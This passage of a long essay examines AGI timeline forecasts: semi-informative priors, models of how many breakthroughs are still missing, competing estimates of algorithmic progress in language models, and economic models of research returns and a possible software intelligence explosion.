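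With one virtual success the yearly chances multiply out neatly. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures, and the central estimate for 2027 is 1 in 370. The chance of 74 further failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443, which equals 369/443, or 83 per cent. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2100 | Median wait |
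|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 51% | 71 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 30% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 17% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 6% | 1,069 years |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI contribute little to the low figures, because with an assumed starting rate of 1 in 1,000, those years barely change the estimate. Anyone who gives AGI a very low chance this century on these grounds must have believed before the research began that it would take many centuries. Davidson regards this as one of his main findings.

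The first row is almost exactly Lindy's law counted from 1956, so Alexander's median of nine years and the Laplace median of 71 come from nearly the same formula. Alexander estimates when the next transformer-sized advance will come, counting from the last one, while Davidson estimates when AGI will come, counting from the start of the field. The two medians are compatible if AGI is several such advances away but conflict if it needs only one more.

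Davidson also tried trials that depend on effort instead of the calendar. In one version, each 1 per cent increase in all the researcher-years so far is a trial. In another, each 1 per cent increase in the training compute of the largest system is a trial. Percentages suit a problem whose difficulty could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Because both inputs were growing fast, more trials fitted into each year, and his central probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent with calendar years to 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent with compute. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives 4 per cent as the first-trial probability, but that is the resulting chance by 2036.)

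To compare the two kinds of effort, he used Hernandez and Brown's finding of a 44-fold saving in compute over seven years. The world's stock of AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he estimated that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute. The compute version therefore depends on the same narrow measurement that led to Bio Anchors' error about algorithms.

The compute trials have also happened faster than his cautious scenario assumed. In that scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million at prices a hundred times lower than in 2020, which would buy about 2,200 times the compute used to train GPT-3. If training compute has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year since 2020, the largest runs have already reached that level, in six years instead of sixteen. Someone using this version should now count all the trials in that scenario as failures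 but expect many more before 2036. In his aggressive scenario, with a $100 billion training run, nearly half the trials remain.

Davidson combined the three versions, assigned a 10 per cent probability to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8 per cent probability of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. He also calculated that the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

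A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the approach useless because nobody can say what the first trial was or what its probability could mean. Davidson's report has a fair answer, which is to drop the trials and read the formula as a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take. He argues that other reasonable distributions would give similar results because the answer depends mainly on the inputs. But then the difficulty is choosing the inputs, and the most important one is a guess that he says could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

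The person in isolation since 1956 is also a poor model of a forecaster in 2026, because that person has never heard of GPT-4, or of a benchmark on which scores went from near zero to above 60 per cent within a year. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose, to get a starting point that other evidence could then move. His 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate without that evidence, but few people need such an estimate, and quoting it as a forecast leaves out the second half of his method, which is to adjust the starting point for the evidence he excluded.

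### When the number needed is unknown

In the Median Group's model, the main uncertainty is how many insights are still missing. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the user states how likely it is that researchers have already found various shares of the insights AI requires. The model fits a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM, and extends it to the date by which researchers would have found the remaining insights.

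Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have found 60 insights and find one more each year. If those 60 are 90 per cent of the total, the last will arrive in about seven years. If they are half, it will take 60 years, and if they are a tenth, 540. To finish by 2100, researchers must already have found at least 45 per cent of the total. The probability of finishing by 2100 is therefore the probability that the user gave to a share of at least 45 per cent, and the history is used only to set that threshold.

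Users who don't want to guess a share can choose a Pareto distribution, which has the same kind of long tail as Lindy's law. In its simplest form, the model becomes Lindy's law applied to insights instead of years, so having found 60 implies an even chance of needing at least 60 more. In the invented example, that would give 55 per cent by 2100. The review gives much lower figures for the actual model: 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. The settings behind those figures must therefore give a lot of weight to the possibility that researchers have found only a small part of what they need. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, this one got 3 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Davidson's and 50 per cent for Bio Anchors.

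Extending a straight line also leaves out luck. In the Median Group's model, the next thirty insights take thirty years if the rate is one a year, whereas in a Poisson process they might take 25 or 35. Luck hardly matters over many small insights, because it averages out, but it would matter a great deal if progress depended on one or two large ones.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, lets both the number and the difficulty vary. The paper is about interest rates, and it needs a probability for each year because people who expect transformative AI may save differently now. Each month is a trial that might bring a breakthrough. If its chance is p and transformative AI needs n breakthroughs, the chance that the last one comes in month t is

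C(t − 1, n − 1) × p^n × (1 − p)^(t − n)

where C(t − 1, n − 1) is the number of ways to place the earlier n − 1 breakthroughs in the earlier months. Maresca then averages this over a beta distribution for p, the same flexible curve that Davidson uses, and over a range of values for n. The result is a negative beta-binomial distribution with an uncertain n. The paper describes the breakthroughs as differing in difficulty, but in the standard form of this distribution one unknown p applies to all of them. It therefore represents a field that is uniformly easy or uniformly hard better than it represents one easy problem followed by a very hard one.

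Of these models, Maresca's looks closest to the problem a forecaster faces. But it isn't evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because Maresca chose the breakthrough settings to reproduce the dates forecast by Cotra and by users of Metaculus, a forecasting site. The model also stops after 60 years and counts any later arrival as "never", so a run starting in 2025 doesn't cover the last fifteen years of the century.

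The people in Maresca's model don't observe individual breakthroughs, but they revise their estimate of n, the number still missing, as time passes without transformative AI. If breakthroughs come every 20 years on average, and one, two or four missing breakthroughs are equally likely, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 79 per cent. After fifteen years without transformative AI, the probability that four were missing at the start rises from 33 to 43 per cent. Someone who also saw two breakthroughs arrive in those years without producing transformative AI would rule out one and two, leaving only four. Maresca mentions this kind of learning as a possible extension. It would require people to agree on what counts as a breakthrough at the time it happens.

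### One after another, or all at once?

The Poisson table assumes that the field as a whole makes one breakthrough at a time and that each one brings transformative AI closer. Suppose instead that transformative AI needs four particular breakthroughs, such as continual learning and better generalisation, and that separate groups work on all four from the start. If each group succeeds on average once every 20 years, the chance that all four succeed by 2100 is 0.975^4, or about 90 per cent, and the median wait is 37 years instead of 73. But if one success every 20 years is the rate for all four groups together, each group succeeds on average only once every 80 years, and the chance falls to 13 per cent. A rate taken from the history of the whole field is closer to the second case, so a forecaster who assumes parallel work would overstate the chance by giving each problem the full historical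 rate.

Some of the field's breakthroughs turn out not to matter for transformative AI. If only half of them matter, the rate of useful breakthroughs is one every 40 years, and the chance of getting four by 2100 drops from 51 to 12 per cent.

Davidson worked through a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements that researchers can pursue in parallel. Starting from Laplace's rule in 1956, and supposing that a given number were still missing in 2020, he got:

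| Achievements still missing in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

These numbers fall so fast because the model treats the difficulty of each achievement as independent of the others, which Davidson points out is a strong assumption. If AGI had needed a thousand achievements and researchers had managed 997 of them, those successes would not change the model's estimates for the last three, which it would still treat as problems that 64 years of work had failed to solve. In practice, a field that keeps solving problems is probably good at solving them, or has found a method that works for many.

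Davidson raised the number of achievements required for AGI from one to a hundred, without assuming that any particular number was still missing, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research fixed. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 to 6.9 per cent, because a project with many parts is unlikely to finish in its first decades, so more of the fixed probability falls in later ones. Believing that AGI has many parts therefore lowers the probability only if one also believes that several of them are still missing.

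Dependence between breakthroughs changes the shape of a forecast even when it barely changes the probability by 2100. Suppose two forecasters both think four breakthroughs are missing. The first is sure the rate is one every 20 years, while the second thinks one every 5 years and one every 50 years are equally likely. Their probabilities by 2100 are almost the same, at 51 and 53 per cent, but by the end of 2045 the first gives about 2 per cent and the second 26. An early breakthrough would give the second forecaster strong evidence that the others will follow quickly, but it wouldn't change the first forecaster's estimate of the rate.

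The rate may also change during the century, in which case m in the Poisson formula is the sum of each year's rate instead of 74 times a constant. A constant rate of one breakthrough every 20 years gives an m of 3.7 and a 51 per cent chance of four breakthroughs by 2100. If the rate starts there but halves every 25 years because ideas get harder to find, m falls to 1.6 and the chance drops to about 7 per cent. The chance that the fourth breakthrough never comes would be 89 per cent, since the rates for all future years add up to only 1.8. If the rate doubles every 25 years instead, m is about 12 and the chance of four by 2100 is over 99 per cent. For someone who thinks four breakthroughs are missing, whether the rate rises or falls matters more than whether today's rate is one every 15 years or one every 25.

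## Does measured algorithmic progress come from discoveries, data or scale?

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers know how capable each model is and roughly how much compute its developer used, and they credit algorithms with whatever compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate technical progress in much the same way, by subtracting the growth of labour and machinery from the growth of output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual version for AI as

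capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic quality. Capability here is an index that would rise in proportion to compute if methods never changed. If the index rises twelvefold while compute rises fourfold, A has tripled.

This kind of remainder includes everything the researchers didn't measure, so it reflects cleaner training text and the help that small models get from the output of larger ones, as well as new methods. To infer a breakthrough rate from A, a forecaster has to know how much each contributes.

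### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on how well it predicted passages from Wikipedia or from an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for the size of the network and the amount of text:

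L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the error, E is its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. They let N and D count for more with each calendar year, so that a network from 2020 behaves like a larger network from 2015. The best-fitting growth rates implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

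The trend gives a 22,000-fold gain when extended from 2014 to 2023. Later papers often attach this figure to 2012–2023, the period the dataset covers, which lowers the implied annual gain from 3.0-fold to 2.5-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so even on this estimate compute contributed more than algorithms.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer alone contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Taken at face value, the field's most famous breakthrough accounted for only about a fifth of the total gain on a log scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

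But the team had built this smoothness into their model. When they allowed the rate to change once, they found a marked speed-up after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. The difference was marginal at most other dates, so they saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up overall, though they couldn't rule out a weaker one. They also tried versions in which the slope of the scaling law changed over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the main model, so the team couldn't tell whether new methods save a constant factor or save more as developers scale up. To see whether progress continued without the transformer, they looked only at other kinds of model, but the interval around their estimate was so wide that it included algorithms getting worse.

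Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain between two actual models. Ho and colleagues found no gap of even 10,000-fold in their dataset, and they warned that recent methods might help very little at the small scales used a decade ago.

### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

Anson Ho, the first author, reviewed the later estimates in the Epoch AI newsletter in 2026. Their error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, including gains from post-training. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day.

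Some of the spread in estimates comes from tiny samples. One method, described earlier, tracks how the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that one comparison implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. Ho discards such cases as obvious outliers, but says they weaken his trust in the method.

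Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the capability level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated how fast the compute needed for image classification fell at different levels of accuracy. It halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, or about threefold a year, and every 0.67 months at 88 per cent, or about 250,000-fold a year. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, their summary of the work, explains that old models may need almost unlimited compute to match the best new ones, so a hard target credits algorithms with nearly all the measured progress. The easy target isn't necessarily better for forecasting, because transformative AI, a level no model has reached, is more like the hard one.

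Another approach starts from the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on it and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is an average of 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

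This result depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA families give factors of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a factor of 20. The LLaMA 3.1 figure is higher because its larger models gained less from their extra compute, and the formula attributes the difference to algorithms. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

### When laboratories differ

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious objection. The 2024 model treats every developer in a given year as equally good at training models, which is false. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the statistical fit attributes to the text some of the reduction in error that came from their methods, and so underestimates the contribution of algorithms. If those laboratories use less text, the fit overestimates it.

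The estimated rate of progress is how fast error falls with time, divided by β, which is how fast error falls as training text grows. The 2024 paper estimated β at about 0.04, but in controlled experiments it is about 0.37. If the experiments are right, the estimated rate is about nine times too high.

The correction divides the exponent by nine, so a threefold annual gain shrinks to 1.13-fold and the 22,000-fold total falls to about threefold. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Whitfill was more cautious and described the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also go the other way. In his simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was measured as 16.5 per cent when better methods coincided with more text, and as 93 per cent when they coincided with less.

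More historical models wouldn't fix this, because developers would still have chosen their compute and data to suit their methods. Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher sets how much compute each method gets.

### Taking the improvements apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind, called ablations, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

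The gains were small. A newer activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each word's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The largest reductions were 1.67, from a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, and 1.87, from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made almost no difference.

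The team also couldn't simply multiply these factors together. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was only 7.9. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original, so the test would exaggerate how much better the new engine is. Multiplying the measured gain by published estimates for three changes the team didn't test (about 2, 3 and 1.6) gives a total of about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger.

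### Gains that grow with compute

The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best results of each. With C as training compute, the error above the floor was

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its compute-equivalent gain keeps rising. At equal error, the gain is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles it. At the error level used in the ablations, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower error, which an LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. An early transformer without the later refinements improved with compute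 at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements seem to reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

A second change, in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text, also matters more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into a bigger network. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed, in work known as Chinchilla, that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at small scales, but the disadvantage of following the older one grows with compute.

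Extrapolating to a typical training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the following total:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between network and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two scale-dependent improvements thus account for 88 per cent of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better ways of splitting text into units or many small improvements might explain the difference. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, according to the paper, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement implied by Moore's law.

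Only one of the two large entries was a breakthrough. The other corrected a mistaken rule, and developers would have noticed the mistake sooner if they had been training bigger models.

The 2023 figure is an extrapolation about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The curves fit the results very closely within the tested range, but a small error in a slope becomes a large error at that distance. If the difference between the two slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller, and the curves still match the results at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which Ho's review quotes, extended the curves somewhat further and gave a total of more than 20,000.

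The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because developers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anybody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap or change its slope. But they gave both designs passages of only 128 word-pieces, which may have favoured the LSTM, since transformers are thought to be especially good with long passages.

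The finding that the transformer improves relative to the LSTM as scale increases is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3,360. Some of this scale-dependence appears at or near the scales tested in the experiments, and earlier work on speech models found the same pattern.

### One set of models, two rates of progress

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, keeping the same design but using more compute each time. This design runs only part of its network for each piece of text and needs about half the training compute of an ordinary "dense" transformer. Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against dense transformers.

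Suppose, to make up a starting point, that an LSTM would need 1,000 times as much compute in the first year:

| Years later | Compute an LSTM would need | Compute a dense transformer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 1,630 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2,660 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 11,500 times | 2 times |

Over five years, the first comparison shows an elevenfold algorithmic improvement, although the developer changed only the budget. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures how poorly an obsolete method would perform at today's budgets, while the second shows that the developer gained nothing from new ideas.

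*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the same problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. It equals the usual A × T as long as T is larger than A, so the historical record would look the same under either formula. The two differ only if compute stops growing, in which case capability keeps rising with A under the usual formula but eventually stalls at T² under this one.

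The vision data have the same limitation. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* assumes that compute and algorithms can replace each other, rather than that both are needed. In a discussion of the paper, a reply to a reader's question said the data can't show whether this is right. Developers almost always train with an amount of compute typical for the time, and few people try to make modern methods work well with very little compute.

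### How much comes from better data?

Scaling up an unchanged design can't explain all of the measured progress, because developers have also changed their training data a great deal. Ho points out in his review that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs aren't very different. He also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

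In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that data account for most of the improvement. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but now they filter text heavily, pay experts to write it and generate large amounts with other models. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one. According to the Epoch AI review, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the reduction for anyone who has to train both.

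An experiment published in September 2026 measured the contributions of models and data separately. The experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models that combined recipes and texts from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP of compute. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the texts from pages linked on Reddit to a carefully filtered crawl of the web. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because scores for predicting text aren't comparable between models trained on different texts.

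At the largest compute budget, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, about two thirds of the gain came from data. Together, the two improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about fifteenfold over six years. As in the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which here is 44.

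These results fit the LSTM experiments better than they first seem to. Gundlach and colleagues used the same text throughout, so better data could not affect their results. The newer experiment began in 2019, when the transformer was already the dominant architecture. Together, the experiments suggest that the transformer accounts for most of the gain over 2012 methods, and that better data contributed more than better model design after 2019, at least at small scale.

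It is unclear how far the data result extends to large models. Filtering probably helps small networks more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Many design improvements are also meant to keep very large training runs stable or make long passages practical to process, so they would show almost no benefit at 10^19 FLOP. Newer datasets weren't always better, either. One did worse than the 2019 dataset, possibly because it contained a lot of legal and scientific text that the benchmarks didn't test.

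Better data may also be a poor explanation for the original 22,000-fold estimate. That estimate was based on how well models predict ordinary text, whereas selecting educational material for training mainly helps models answer questions about reasoning and knowledge. Data improvements better explain the benchmark-based estimates, which show faster progress.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes thinks the usual estimates of algorithmic progress combine very different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he sorts progress into five groups: improvements to the core learning method, such as the transformer; techniques that reduce the compute needed to process long passages; adjustments for particular hardware; better data; and changes, such as reasoning training, that don't simply save compute. Apart from the transformer, he credits the first group with less than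 a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 per cent a year.

Byrnes is especially doubtful about Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. If that rate had held for seven years, algorithms would have improved about 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, falls to 40 per cent because they are harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60. Its engineers may reasonably record a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who also counts all the new chips as extra compute has counted that gain twice. Alternatively, Amodei may have meant that the rate had only recently reached fourfold. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei knows the subject about as well as anyone.

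As a check on his breakdown, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall might break down like this:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Adjustments to the hardware and set-up | 2.5 |
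| Better data | 8 |

Only the total was observed. The hardware factor follows from a published price trend, and he chose the others to be plausible, so the table shows that his account is possible but doesn't confirm it. Methods and data together give a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, which is close to the 1.57 from the experiment that combined recipes and texts. Both comparisons start with GPT-2 and stay at small scale, where an improvement that depends on compute can have little effect.

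### What a smooth trend says about the breakthrough rate

If compute keeps growing as it has, and developers keep improving data and methods as they have, effective compute may well continue to rise at the measured rate, whatever the mix of causes. A forecaster who extrapolates this trend shouldn't add another breakthrough like the transformer on top, because the trend already includes the transformer and the growth in its value.

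The same trend is very weak evidence of how often breakthroughs come. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency grew about 2.1 times a year for eleven years with a single new architecture. If each discovery had instead multiplied efficiency by a constant factor of ten, three or four discoveries would have produced the same growth. Both histories would produce a similar slope, and a model that assumes steady exponential growth would fit either.

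A threefold annual trend allows at most one tenfold breakthrough about every two years, provided each breakthrough's gain stays tenfold as compute grows. But the transformer's gain was about 8-fold in the smallest experiments, 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. A method that saves only 20 per cent of compute today could be the main source of measured progress ten years from now. Anyone who counts breakthroughs by size therefore has to specify the amount of compute at which the gains are measured.

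The experiments are more informative than the trend because they examine what changed. Of the architectural changes between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the transformer stands out as a breakthrough. They conclude that progress was more punctuated than smooth and that future gains may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. The first conclusion is fair for the gains they measured, but a single case gives little support to the second. If breakthroughs arrive at random, one in eleven years is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with average rates from one every two years to one every 430. The transformer is also already on every historical list, so it can't count as new evidence for the rates estimated from those lists. The study ends before reasoning models appeared and leaves out all training after the main stage, where many of the recent gains were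 made.

The baseline used to measure algorithmic progress may affect a forecast date more than the number of breakthroughs does. Bio Anchors, for example, measures its requirement against the methods of 2020, which were already transformers, so its forecast should count improvement over those transformers and shouldn't count the LSTM's growing disadvantage. The small-scale experiment that started from GPT-2 gives a rate of 1.57 times a year, which would lengthen the wait for twelve orders of magnitude by about four years compared with a threefold rate. But it is too early to replace the threefold rate, because the sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses a transformer baseline, and it includes large recent models and some of the gains from later stages of training, both of which the experiment left out.

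## What could raise or lower the rate of breakthroughs?

Every estimate of the breakthrough rate comes from decades when the number of AI researchers and the computing power available to them grew very fast. Extending such a rate to 2100 requires assuming either that this growth will continue or that it did not affect the rate. Economists treat research as production, in which the output of ideas depends on how fast the inputs grow.

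### Researchers, experiments and ideas already found

Let X be research effort, which combines the people doing research, the compute they use for experiments and the AI systems that help them. Let A again be algorithmic efficiency, which here also measures the stock of ideas already found. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies to AI, A grows each year by

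dA/dt = c × X^λ × A^(1 − β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces fewer than twice as many ideas, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could improve methods by the same percentage every year. Studies of older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, put β well above zero, so steady progress there has required more and more research.

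If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at ρ times the growth rate of effort, where ρ = λ/β is the returns parameter. Doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency if ρ is 1 and quadruples it if ρ is 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts ρ at about 1, because it estimates that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year.

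If ρ and λ are both 1, and research effort has tripled every year until now but then stays at today's level, progress would slow sharply. All past research adds up to about eleven months of work at today's pace, because earlier effort was so much smaller. The next doubling of efficiency would therefore take eleven months, the one after that 22 and the third 44. By 2100 efficiency would have risen about 80-fold, an increase that would take four years if efficiency kept tripling annually.

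Human effort can't keep tripling every year for long. Frontier companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, but a workforce of 1,000 that tripled annually would exceed the world's current population within 15 years.

### When research speeds itself up

AI systems could remove this limit by doing the research themselves. Suppose they do all of it, and that doubling the efficiency of their methods doubles the research effort from the same chips. Research effort X then grows in proportion to efficiency A, and the growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if ρ is above 1. This is called a software intelligence explosion. If ρ is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows.

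Davidson's 2023 model used a ρ of 1.25. With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 13 per cent less time than the one before. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that some advances work better at larger scale, so algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve ρ to about 0.6 and make each doubling take 52 per cent longer than the last.

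Published estimates of ρ fall on both sides of 1. They assume threefold algorithmic progress a year. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the rate is tenfold, which would roughly double ρ if effort grew as before. However, the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that the estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from training bigger models, and correcting for this would lower ρ. By the end of his review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before, though he doesn't rule one out.

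### How much compute does a new idea need?

The rate of breakthroughs also depends on whether AI researchers could find new methods without many more chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Training GPT-2 two years later took about fifty times as many.

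About half of the innovations used less compute than GPT-2's training run. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that companies now use by the tens of thousands. Nine used hardly any operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, needed machines about 600 times as powerful as those used to develop the transformer.

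The compute used by innovations that needed a significant amount of it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than computing became cheaper. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or 25,000 times as many as the transformer. But the trend measures how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments, and Barnett thinks researchers could manage with less.

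His figures also leave out failed experiments and later work to check that an idea holds up in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Finding a breakthrough can therefore take far more compute than his figures suggest.

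Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked instead how much compute an innovation needs before it is useful. Their terms for improvements that do and don't depend on scale are compute-dependent and compute-independent. They estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results and then tested several techniques on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

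| Advance | Classification | Gain from published results | Measured gain, smaller model | Measured gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
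| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |

(Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the others, and multi-query attention saves memory. Layer normalisation keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and rotary encoding tells it where each word stands.)

The two compute-dependent techniques in the experiment did better in the larger model, as the team expected, but neither beat the ordinary version. The supposedly compute-independent techniques did worse in the larger model. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way of running the attention step, they gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one, so they also depend on scale. Both models were very small, and the team stopped training them long before they stopped improving. The evidence that the biggest gains are compute-dependent comes almost entirely from published comparisons,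 in which the models also differed in other ways.

Josephson (2025), one of the team, draws a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, arguing that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have trouble finding the next one. The transformer is a poor example, because the 20-fold gain in the table comes from a model that took only about 3 × 10^18 operations to train, so its advantage was already clear on a small machine. Sanderson and colleagues say that their classification concerns the scale at which an advance pays off, which may be much larger than the scale at which somebody discovers it.

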